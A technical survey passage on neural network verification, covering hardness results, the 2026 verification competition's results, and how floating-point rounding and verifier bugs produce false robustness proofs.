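Because M can be as large as we like, a fast verifier that always certified a fixed fraction of r* could tell the two cases apart, which would imply P = NP. The same holds if the fraction shrinks as the network grows, because even an M as large as 2 to the power of the number of vertices takes few bits to write down.

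### How simple can a hard network be?

Sälzer and Lange prove that exact verification remains hard under several natural restrictions on the network. Finding an input that meets given limits on the inputs and outputs is still NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. It is also NP-hard when every neuron takes at most two inputs, or when all weights and constants come from just three values: zero, one negative number and one positive number. Restricting the weights to −1, 0 and 1, for example, doesn't make exact verification easy in general.

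Froese and colleagues' 2024 paper shows that the problem also stays hard whatever the shape of the input region. For networks with one hidden layer and one output, deciding whether the output stays below a fixed threshold is coNP-hard on any region that contains a small ball, in any of the usual norms. Before the centre is moved into the region, the networks in the proof have no bias terms, so halving an input halves the output. A counterexample far from the centre can therefore be scaled down to lie as close to the centre as we like. However, this argument places the centre exactly on the threshold. If the margin at the centre is positive, a sufficiently small ball is always safe, so keeping the problem hard in smaller balls requires larger weights or a smaller margin.

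Sälzer and Lange had already proved the case of one hidden layer and one output for boxes of inputs, although the paper describes that case as previously open. The paper's result extends theirs to every region with an interior.

### Cases with polynomial-time algorithms

Sälzer and Lange note that exact verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, because the number of cases is then bounded. The same reasoning applies if only the number of unstable neurons is limited, however large the rest of the network is.

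Exact verification can also be easier when the number of inputs is limited. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each ReLU changes state along a straight line. A hundred lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, so nearly all of the roughly 10³⁰ combinations of states of a hundred ReLUs are impossible. Froese and colleagues' 2025 paper gives an algorithm that lists the regions layer by layer and solves a linear program in each. For d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons, its running time is n^(hd) times a polynomial in the size of the problem, which is polynomial if both d and h are fixed.

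A polynomial-time algorithm can still take far too long. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. Fifty ReLUs with five inputs can divide a region into at most about 2.4 million parts, so six layers could produce up to 1.8 × 10³⁸ regions. That is much less than 2³⁰⁰, but no computer could list that many.

Froese and colleagues show that, under the exponential time hypothesis, the time needed to verify a shallow network exactly must include the problem size N raised to a power that grows with the number of inputs d. This rules out a running time such as 2^d × N², in which d affects only a multiplying factor. Their proof encodes the search for a clique, a set of k vertices in a graph that are all connected to one another. Each of the network's k inputs selects one vertex, and the maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the clique exists and at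 least 1 lower if it doesn't. The hypothesis implies that the exponent of N in the time needed to find a clique must grow in proportion to k, so the exponent for verification must also grow with the number of inputs.

The same paper proves that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, if their depth is unlimited. Its construction stores an assignment in the digits of one number. With ten variables numbered from 0 to 9, for instance, the input 472 would mean that variables 4, 7 and 2 are true. Each of the first hidden layers extracts one digit, and the remaining layers evaluate the formula. The input needs as many digits as there are true variables, so this construction depends more on exact arithmetic than the 3-SAT construction does.

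Some special structures make the problem easier for any number of inputs. In the hand-worked network, the ReLUs only lower the margin, so the margin is a concave function. On a ball with flat sides, a concave function has its minimum at a corner. An ℓ1 ball with d inputs has 2d corners, so an exact verifier can run the network at each one. Around (0, 0), the four corners have margins of 2 − 2ε, 2, 2 − ε and 2 − ε. The smallest, 2 − 2ε, reaches 0 at ε = 1, which confirms that the ℓ1 radius is 1. An ℓ∞ ball has 2^d corners, so the same method takes time exponential in d.

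Froese and colleagues find a similar contrast in computing Lipschitz constants for networks whose weights guarantee a convex output. They give a polynomial-time algorithm for ℓ1, but their algorithm for ℓ∞ runs in 2^d times polynomial time.

### What hardness does not rule out

All these theorems concern the worst case. They show that a fast exact method for every network would imply things most researchers think are false. They don't show that any particular network is hard to verify, because a theorem about how running time grows with network size doesn't give the running time for a network of a given size. Katz and colleagues make the same point about their own result, noting that satisfiability is also NP-complete, yet satisfiability solvers often perform reasonably well in practice.

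Training doesn't normally produce networks like the ones in these proofs, whose weights encode a formula or a graph. Sälzer and Lange argue that the conditions for hardness are easy to meet in practical applications, because real networks have at least one hidden layer and a few different weights. So the usual architectures can represent networks that are hard to verify, but these reductions don't establish whether training on real data tends to produce them.

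A fast incomplete method can prove robustness for many networks, particularly after certified training, which Li and colleagues treat as a complement to verification. This does not conflict with the hardness theorems, because they apply to a verifier that must handle any network it receives. A designer who also chooses the network can look for one whose robustness is easy to prove.

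## How far do complete verifiers get in practice?

Complete verifiers settle most of the problems researchers now give them, but on some image classifiers they still run out of time on as many as one input in seven. Completeness guarantees an answer only if the verifier has unlimited time. Under any fixed limit, a sound verifier has to answer "unknown" on some instances, if only because some networks are too large to read in time. Researchers have to measure how often this happens on networks that people actually train.

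A longer time limit helps only modestly. In the β-CROWN experiments, the verifier processed roughly 2,250 branches per second. At that speed, 1,000 seconds is enough to try every combination of states for 21 unstable neurons, and 10,000 seconds is enough for 24. A verifier that finishes on a network with hundreds of unstable neurons does so because its bounds let it discard large groups of combinations at once.

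### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

In 2017, Katz and colleagues checked properties of 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs. Checking one property of one network took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The same networks are still a benchmark in the annual verification competition. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance, and the verifier α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them.

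Tjeng and colleagues then computed the first exact adversarial accuracy of an MNIST classifier. Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images on which the network is correct and truly robust at a given ε. At ε = 0.1, 4.38% of images had counterexamples, so the exact adversarial accuracy was 95.62%. Computing an exact figure requires the verifier to determine whether each image has a counterexample. If it times out on some images, it can give only a range.

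Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University measured how wide that range can be. He used certified training to produce six image classifiers, all convolutional networks of a design called CNN-7, in a standard or a wider version. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. From these cases he picked 60, ranging from easy to unsolved, for a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training. Ladner and colleagues give his measurements in their report on the 2026 competition. The last column below adds the time-outs to the certified accuracy, because any image on which the verifier timed out might be robust.

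| Images and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
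| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 images (4.99%). Those images took about 35 days of computing.

The first two rows show how time-outs can affect a comparison. The standard network's certified accuracy is almost six percentage points higher than the wide network's. But the verifier timed out on more than twice as many images for the wide network. If most of those images are robust, the wide network is the better of the two, and these results don't show whether they are.

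Time-outs were rarer at 8/255, even though the balls are larger. A likely reason is that training for a larger radius relies more on interval bounds, which makes a network easier to verify but less accurate. All six networks came from training methods designed to make verification easier, so 4.99% is probably low for networks of this size in general. Kaulen sees verification as a growing bottleneck for certified training, because a better network is of limited use if nobody can verify its guarantees in reasonable time.

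### The 2026 competition

The competition runs every tool on the same instances. In 2026, its regular track had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, which covered many properties besides robustness. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which normally add up to no more than six hours. Each team picks one of several machines that cost the same to rent, with or without a graphics processor (GPU).

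A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each wrong one. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. On Challenging Certified Training, for example, α,β-CROWN had 380 points and the runner-up had 330, so their scores were 100 and 86.8. A tool's overall score is the sum of its scores on all benchmarks.

| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
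|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |
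| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 759 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 695 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 355 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 254 | 0 |

Ladner and colleagues note that, as in the previous year, the best tools run branch and bound with linear bounds on GPUs. α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* ranked only seven tools.

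α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances, but that percentage depends heavily on what people submitted. Almost a third of the instances come from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with 128 ReLUs each, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those. It also solved every instance in 12 other benchmarks. Of the 209 instances it failed to solve, 190 belong to just five benchmarks, all of them image classifiers: 77 in a set of small transformers, 40 in CIFAR-100, 28 in a set of fully connected networks, 23 in Tiny ImageNet and 22 in Challenging Certified Training.

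That last benchmark has ten images for each of Kaulen's six networks. For each network, he chose four images that α,β-CROWN had settled within 100 seconds, three that it had taken longer to settle and three on which it had timed out. The competition's time limit averaged six minutes per image. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, Vibecheck settled 33, and no other tool settled more than 20.

Vibecheck, which came second, is a new tool written largely by AI. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI model writes from a person's description of what it should do. The tool combines linear bounds, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and several other known techniques with a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that the team describes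 as "maybe new".

Bak's group also entered nnenum, an older verifier that runs without a GPU, and it solved fewer than half as many instances as Vibecheck. A beginner might not have been able to produce Vibecheck, since Bak has built verifiers for years and helps to organise the competition. The AI also had published methods to draw on. Still, Vibecheck finished within 3% of the winner's score, and none of its answers was penalised.

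### Attack, cheap bound, then splitting

Most of these tools start with an attack, because a single counterexample is enough to disprove the property. If the attack finds nothing, they compute a quick bound over the whole ball and split only if that bound doesn't prove the property.

The hand-worked network needs a different stage at each of three radii. At ε = 1.1, a gradient attack that starts to the right of the centre soon reaches a counterexample. At ε = 0.6, the attack fails, but the linear bound 2 − 3ε is 0.2, which proves robustness. At ε = 0.9, the same bound is −0.7, so the verifier has to split the square into the three regions found earlier. Some tools add steps in between. NNV, for instance, tries two increasingly tight approximations before an exact analysis.

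Kaulen entered a tool, SuperSimple, that stops after the first two stages. It runs a gradient attack, then CROWN, then a version of CROWN that adjusts the slopes of its lines, and if none of these works it answers "unknown". It solved 46% of all instances without a GPU. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the expensive third stage pays off mainly in proofs. How much it adds varies from one benchmark to another:

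| Benchmark | Proofs by SuperSimple | Proofs by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 120 | 121 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 21 | 25 |
| Sentence classifiers | 161 | 418 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 54 | 139 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 0 | 27 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 127 |

On the malware classifiers, splitting gained a single proof. The zero for CIFAR-100 is partly because the team that proposed this benchmark had removed every image that plain CROWN could prove. SuperSimple would have scored better on a random sample of test images.

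### Different verifiers solve different instances

König studied whether lower-ranked tools solve anything that the winner misses, which a ranking doesn't show. He ran eight complete verifiers from the 2022 competition and earlier on 79 networks from the research literature, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10. Each verifier had up to an hour per image on 100 images per network, at ε = 0.012. He left every tool at its default settings, as a new user would, whereas competition teams adapt theirs to the benchmarks. The table covers the ReLU networks without pooling layers, which make up 2,500 instances for each dataset.

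| Verifier | Runs on | MNIST solved | CIFAR-10 solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 76 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 | 307 |
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 2,332 |

BaDNB was the weakest GPU tool on MNIST and the strongest on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, each of the five CPU tools solved between 16 and 26 instances that the other four did not. BaBSB solved the fewest instances overall, but it was the only CPU tool to solve 23 of them.

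König concludes that the leading verifiers complement one another and that none dominates. Running two of them for half the time each can therefore solve more instances than running one for the full time. On CIFAR-10, half an hour of Neurify plus half an hour of VeriNet solved 963 instances, compared with 915 for a full hour of Neurify. On MNIST, combining VeriNet and nnenum raised the number solved by only 1%, from 1,799 to 1,817.

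The radius also affects how the tools compare. When König repeated the tests at nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04, Marabou solved 784 MNIST instances that no other CPU tool could, and its advantage grew with the radius. GPUs cost more to rent, so he also compared the tools at equal cost by cutting the GPU tools' time limit to about 77 seconds. The GPU tools were still the cheapest option in many cases, but Marabou and VeriNet still solved instances that they missed.

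Some of these differences have little to do with algorithms. All of BaDNB's 1,312 failures on MNIST were program errors, such as unsupported network structures, rather than time-outs. Every CPU tool failed in this way on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 CIFAR-10 instances. Neurify could not read many of the MNIST networks because it requires a different array format for images. A tool that can't load a network is as useless to someone trying to verify it as one that is too slow, but these failures don't show which search method is better.

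α,β-CROWN looks closer to dominant in the 2026 results, where it had the best score, alone or tied, on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. But Vibecheck, which placed second, found 39 counterexamples on Tiny ImageNet to α,β-CROWN's 38, so it solved at least one instance there that α,β-CROWN missed.

### What sizes and architectures are within reach?

The number of parameters is a poor guide to whether a verifier will succeed. The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties, which allow changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image. Yet no tool settled more than 152 of the 180 instances for the fully connected image classifiers, which have seven layers of 250 ReLUs and at most about a million parameters. The 30-second time limit explains part of this. The rest depends on how many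 neurons the allowed changes leave unstable, which in turn depends on ε and on how the network was trained.

Complete verifiers can also handle residual networks, in which some connections skip over layers. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks use such networks, with 17 to 19 convolutional layers and up to 3.8 million parameters. With 100 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 CIFAR-100 instances and 177 of 200 Tiny ImageNet instances. The benchmarks' proposers had already removed the easy instances.

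Robustness is much harder to prove for binary networks, whose weights and activations are mostly −1 or 1. The competition included three such networks, which recognise traffic signs. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, and no tool proved robustness for any of them.

For transformers, the evidence comes mainly from two small image classifiers, one with two layers and one with three. Each has three attention heads and at most 76,000 parameters, whereas large language models have billions. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the classifiers as a benchmark, replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. The networks classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At ε = 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 instances robust in up to 100 seconds each, and Vibecheck proved 111.

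Another tool, ACT, returned "robust" on all 200. These results may be correct, but the proposers had already removed nearly every image for which an attack found a counterexample, so a program that always returned "robust" would have done just as well. The proposers warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools.

Memory is a separate limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard programs for interval and linear bounds have to keep their matrices on one GPU. These matrices can be far larger than the network. To bound 100,000 neurons by linear functions of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet image, a verifier needs a matrix with 15 billion entries, which takes 60 gigabytes at four bytes each. The competition's GPUs had at most 24 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapt two techniques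 from large-model training to divide such matrices among several GPUs. This makes room for larger networks, but it doesn't reduce the number of cases that a complete verifier may have to split.

### Choosing a method for the job

A complete verifier is the natural choice when someone wants an exact answer about one small network. Controllers for physical systems are good candidates because they often have only a few inputs. One benchmark in 2026 had 12 instances about safety conditions for control systems with two to six inputs, and three tools settled all of them. An engineer with only one such network to check can also let a hard instance run for days.

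Screening a large test set calls for the staged approach, with a short time limit on the last stage. For the malware classifiers, a user could have skipped the last stage and lost the result for only one instance in 150. Skipping it would be a poor choice for Kaulen's networks, because which network looks better depends on the images that need splitting. MathWorks, whose MATLAB software includes an interface to α,β-CROWN, warns that the complete mode can need much more memory and time. Reports should give the share of time-outs next to the certified accuracy, because readers need both to work out the range in which the true robust accuracy lies.

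Only very fast bounds are practical inside a training loop. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 100 passes through them require five million bounds. At one second each, these would take 58 days, and α,β-CROWN took far longer than that per image on many of Kaulen's images. Certified training therefore uses interval bounds and runs the complete verifier only on the finished network.

Some networks are too large for any complete verifier, or use functions such as softmax for which splitting never makes the bounds exact. A single pass of linear bounds may still prove some of their properties. If it doesn't, randomised smoothing is the next option for adversarial changes to the input, and a conformal method may be enough if only random changes matter.

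## Are verifiers sound when run on real computers?

Most verifiers are not sound in the strict sense when they run on a real computer. Soundness theorems usually assume that the verifier and the network both calculate with exact real numbers, but computers round most results. A proof of robustness can be false because of rounding in the verifier, rounding in the deployed network, or a bug in the verifier's code. Fixing one of these problems often doesn't fix the other two.

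### How rounding changes a sum

Double precision, the 64-bit number format of most scientific software, keeps 53 significant binary digits. It can store every whole number up to 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion), but only the even ones between 2⁵³ and 2⁵⁴. The number 2⁵³ + 1 lies halfway between two numbers that the format can store, and the standard rounding rule picks 2⁵³. The order of addition then decides the result:

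(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

Networks usually run in single precision, where the same thing happens at 2²⁴ (about 17 million). In half precision it happens at 2,048. A layer adds hundreds of products, and different processors and software libraries add them in different orders. *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking neural network computations, notes that a deployed network's output can vary with the order of additions, how operations are merged and how work is scheduled.

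Rounding in the verifier can turn a negative bound into a positive one. Suppose the exact lower bound on a margin is

−2⁵³ − 1 + 2⁵³ + 0.5 = −0.5

A computer that adds from left to right gets 0.5, and the verifier answers "robust".

A robustness result that is correct in exact arithmetic can fail when the network runs on a computer, because the computer rounds. One example is the hand-worked network in double precision, with ε = 1 − 2⁻⁵³, the largest number below 1 that the format can store. In exact arithmetic the lowest margin in the square is 2 − 2ε = 2⁻⁵², which is positive, so the network is robust. But at the point (ε, 0.5), the computer rounds the first ReLU's input up from 1.5 − 2⁻⁵³ to 1.5. It then rounds the sum of the two ReLU outputs up from 2 − 2⁻⁵³ to 2, so class B ties with class A. A program that subtracted the two outputs from 2 one at a time would get a positive margin at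 the same point.

### Which network do the bounds describe?

Szász and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "soundness" on a computer. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network's output in exact arithmetic, even though the verifier itself rounds. It is practically sound if its bounds hold for the output that the deployed network computes, with its precision and order of operations. That order may change between runs.

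Verifiers usually achieve theoretical soundness through interval arithmetic with outward rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Szász and colleagues prove that this does not give practical soundness, and the sum above shows why. A verifier that calculates (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 never needs to round, so its lower and upper limits are both 1. This range contains the exact value, but not the 0 that a network gets by adding in the other order.

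The range contains the network's result at every step if the verifier uses the same precision and order of operations as the network, because rounding down never gives a larger number than ordinary rounding and rounding up never gives a smaller one. The range for (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³, for example, runs from 0 to 2. If the order can vary, the range has to cover the results of every order the hardware might use, and there are more than 34 million ways to add just ten numbers. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness therefore takes far more computation, and none of the verifiers they tested was practically sound.

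Researchers had known of the problem for some years. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found counterexamples to the proofs of two verifiers by looking for inputs almost exactly ε from a decision boundary. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, showed how to design a network whose actual robustness differs radically from what a complete verifier computes. Slightly perturbing the network's weights stopped this attack, but they conjectured that other attacks exist.

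Many verifiers don't account for rounding. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

### Bugs in verifiers

The 206 SoundnessBench instances, each with a planted counterexample, test verifiers for false proofs directly. Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on these instances with a limit of 100 seconds each, and three of them produced false proofs:

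| Verifier | Networks affected | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | average pooling | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | average pooling | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | average pooling | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | average pooling | 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | tanh, transformers | 29 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, although neither could read the transformers.

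An average-pooling layer replaces each small window of values with its mean. Zhou and colleagues traced the errors on these networks to auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to compute bounds. The library treated the step from one window to the next as equal to the window's width. When the two differed, it returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have fixed the bug, and both verifiers now include the fix. Marabou's developers suspect a fault in its interaction with the optimiser Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

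The pooling bug shows a weakness in the usual check of comparing several tools' answers. When they split neurons, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave the same ten wrong answers because they shared the faulty code. Comparison also fails when no tool can find a counterexample. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou appeared to prove every instance in a set of transformers, and no other tool could refute any of them. The organisers later found that the proofs were unsound.

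A verifier can also prove the wrong property if it misreads the file that describes the property. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's old file format had no precise syntax, so each team wrote its own reader and the tools accepted slightly different files. A new version with a formal grammar came into use in 2026.

The verifier ACT tests for bugs by running the network on sample inputs and checking that every value falls within the limits ACT computed for it. This takes little computation. A value outside the limits reveals an error, unless it is so close that rounding could explain it. If all values fall inside, the limits may still be wrong for inputs the test did not sample.

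### When is a counterexample close enough?

Rounding also makes it harder to decide which answers are wrong. In 2025, the competition's organisers discovered that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They therefore scored the tools twice. One set of scores accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly when they reran it, and the other allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* gives these counts of incorrect results, which include violations reported without a valid counterexample:

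| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The tools' answers were the same in both columns. The tolerance admitted more counterexamples, and each one made "the property holds" a wrong answer for that instance. SobolBox had 382 fewer accepted proofs, which accounts for the whole increase in its wrong answers. The change also reversed the order of NNV and nnenum in the overall ranking.

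A tolerance can cause a correct proof to be counted as an error. The hand-worked network is robust at ε = 0.9999999, where its lowest margin is 0.0000002. That margin is within 10⁻⁶ of zero, so the looser rule would accept the point (ε, 0) as a counterexample. The tolerance in effect replaces the property with a stricter one that the network doesn't satisfy.

For 2026 the organisers adopted a compromise. The input of a counterexample must lie exactly inside the permitted region, with no tolerance. The organisers run the network on this input on a CPU, using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and proves that any tool that answered "holds" was wrong. If the output misses a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the counterexample goes into a separate class. The tool that found it gets full points, but the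 organisers don't use the counterexample against other tools.

Under this rule, one tool could prove the small network robust at ε = 0.9999999, another could submit (ε, 0) as a counterexample, and both would get full points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule does not settle such borderline cases. The reference program also rounds, so its output can differ from the exact output. Using the same reference program every time makes the decision repeatable, but the decision still depends on that program.

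Eight of the 13 tools had incorrect results in 2026:

| Tool | Incorrect, or counterexample missing | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

These counts include cases where a tool reported a violation without a valid counterexample, so they aren't counts of false proofs alone. Many of Agate's 955 results may be of this kind, because the tool, an unfinished prototype, got no credit for any counterexample. The counts can also be too low, because false proofs can go unnoticed. The benchmarks and the rule both changed, so SobolBox's fall from 55 or 437 to 2 doesn't measure how much the tool improved.

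### Remedies and what they cost

No single remedy in the table deals with all three causes of false proofs.

| Remedy | Rounding in the verifier | Rounding in the network | Bugs in the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outward rounding | yes | no | no |
| Bounds on the network's rounding | yes, if the verifier also tracks its own | yes, for the arithmetic it assumes | no |
| Fixed-point deployment | depends on the solver | yes, with an exact model of the device | no |
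| Proofs that another program checks | yes, if the checker is exact | no | yes, if the checker is correct |
| Formally verified certifier | yes, if it is exact | only if its theorem covers rounding | yes, in the verified part |

**Outward rounding.** For the bound whose exact value is −0.5, outward rounding gives −1.5, which is looser but safe, instead of the false 0.5. PyRAT uses this method, but it is far from universal. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026), which certifies networks that process long sequences, computed most of its results in double precision without outward rounding. The paper rechecked one group of certificates with directed rounding, but even that check relies on a measured but unproved limit on the errors of five library functions.

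**Bounds on the network's rounding.** Murray's method starts from the Lipschitz check, which certifies a ball if the margin at its centre exceeds L·ε. A network that rounds has no Lipschitz constant, because its output can jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are almost identical. Murray therefore keeps the constant L of the exact network and adds two error terms:

margin at the centre > L·ε + E(centre) + E(ball)

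E(centre) bounds how far rounding can have shifted the margin computed at the centre, and E(ball) bounds the shift at any other point of the ball. Both bounds rest on a standard result that, whatever the order of the additions, the total error in a sum is at most about the number of additions, times the format's relative rounding error, times the sum of the terms' absolute values. For 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, this gives an error of at most about 4, so the value computed in any order must lie between roughly −3 and 5. This range is loose, since the computed value can only be 0 or 1.

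For the hand-worked network at (0, 0) in single precision, the two terms add up to about 0.0000011. The certified ℓ2 radius falls from 1 to about 0.9999994. In half precision it falls to about 0.995.

Larger networks can lose much more, because every layer adds rounding errors and can enlarge those from earlier layers. Murray compared the method with GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors that can also account for rounding. The table gives the single-precision results, as the percentage of test images that each method certified and the network classified correctly. "Exact" means the method ignored the network's rounding, and "measured" is a variant explained below.

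| Images | Murray, exact | With rounding | With rounding, measured | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| Handwriting, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

GPUPoly's results are for an ℓ∞ ball that fits inside Murray's ℓ2 ball, so they required proving a weaker property. Murray also ran GPUPoly in a setting that leaves out some of the rounding error, which favours GPUPoly. GPUPoly's own single-precision setting certified almost nothing on three of these four networks. GPUPoly's analysis adds an allowance for rounding error at every product, and these allowances compound across layers.

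Murray's method lost the most on CIFAR-10, because the rounding terms grow with the size of the input, and a CIFAR-10 image has many pixel values and a small certified radius. A handwriting network with the same architecture lost less than one percentage point.

The measured variant recovers part of the loss by running the network again in double precision before deployment. It measures how far the single-precision result has drifted at the centre and how large the values inside the network are, and uses these measurements in place of worst-case estimates. In half precision, neither Murray's method nor GPUPoly certified any image.

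The guarantee also depends on the arithmetic the method assumes. Murray found that TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, replaces extremely small single-precision results with zero, which the standard rounding model doesn't allow. An appendix extends the theory to cover this by slightly enlarging the error terms, but this extension has no machine-checked proof.

Other approaches model the rounded network more directly but have so far handled only smaller networks. According to Murray, Yang and colleagues tested FMIPVerify, a mixed-integer method they published in 2024, on images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, translate networks into C code and run general program verifiers on it. Their benchmark includes networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and the verifiers solve few of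 its instances.

**Fixed-point deployment.** A device that uses fixed-point arithmetic stores every number as a whole number of small units, such as 1/256. Adding whole numbers is exact unless the total exceeds the device's range, so the order of the additions doesn't change the result. In 64-bit integers, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ equals 1 in any order. Products still need rounding, but the device follows a fixed rule that a verifier can copy. Mistry, Saha and Biswas encode this arithmetic bit for bit as a mixed-integer program in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*. On the instances that both could solve, their tool was about ten times as fast as earlier methods that reason about individual bits.

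*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) explains why floating-point arithmetic is harder to analyse than fixed-point arithmetic. Each digit of a fixed-point sum depends only on the matching digits of the two numbers and a carry from the digit before. Adding floating-point numbers requires first shifting one to line up with the other.

Converting a network to fixed-point arithmetic for deployment may change its outputs, and the proof applies only to the converted network. If the solver that searches for the proof uses floating point, rounding in the verifier also remains a problem.

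**Proofs that another program checks.** A verifier can produce a proof along with its answer. For the hand-worked network at ε = 0.9, the proof could consist of one line per case:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| active | active | 1/5 + 2(9/10 − x₁) |
| active | inactive | 1/5 + (9/10 − x₁) + (9/10 − x₂) |
| inactive | active | 1/5 + (9/10 − x₁) + (9/10 + x₂) |
| inactive | inactive | 2 |

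No bracket can be negative inside the square, so the margin is at least 1/5 in every case. A checker has to confirm that the table covers all four cases and that each formula equals the margin in its case. The checker can be a short program that uses exact fractions, however complicated the search for the proof was. If rounding or a bug gave the verifier a wrong formula, the check would fail.

The same idea works inside a verifier that relies on linear programs. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) solves them in fast floating-point arithmetic, then checks the result with exact fractions.

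The main drawback of proofs is their length. A branch-and-bound proof needs an entry for every region that the search closes, which can mean hundreds of thousands of entries. Zhou and colleagues note that each existing proof system works only with a particular verifier. A checked proof also does not account for rounding in the deployed network unless the checker's rules include it. The competition's organisers hope to require proofs eventually.

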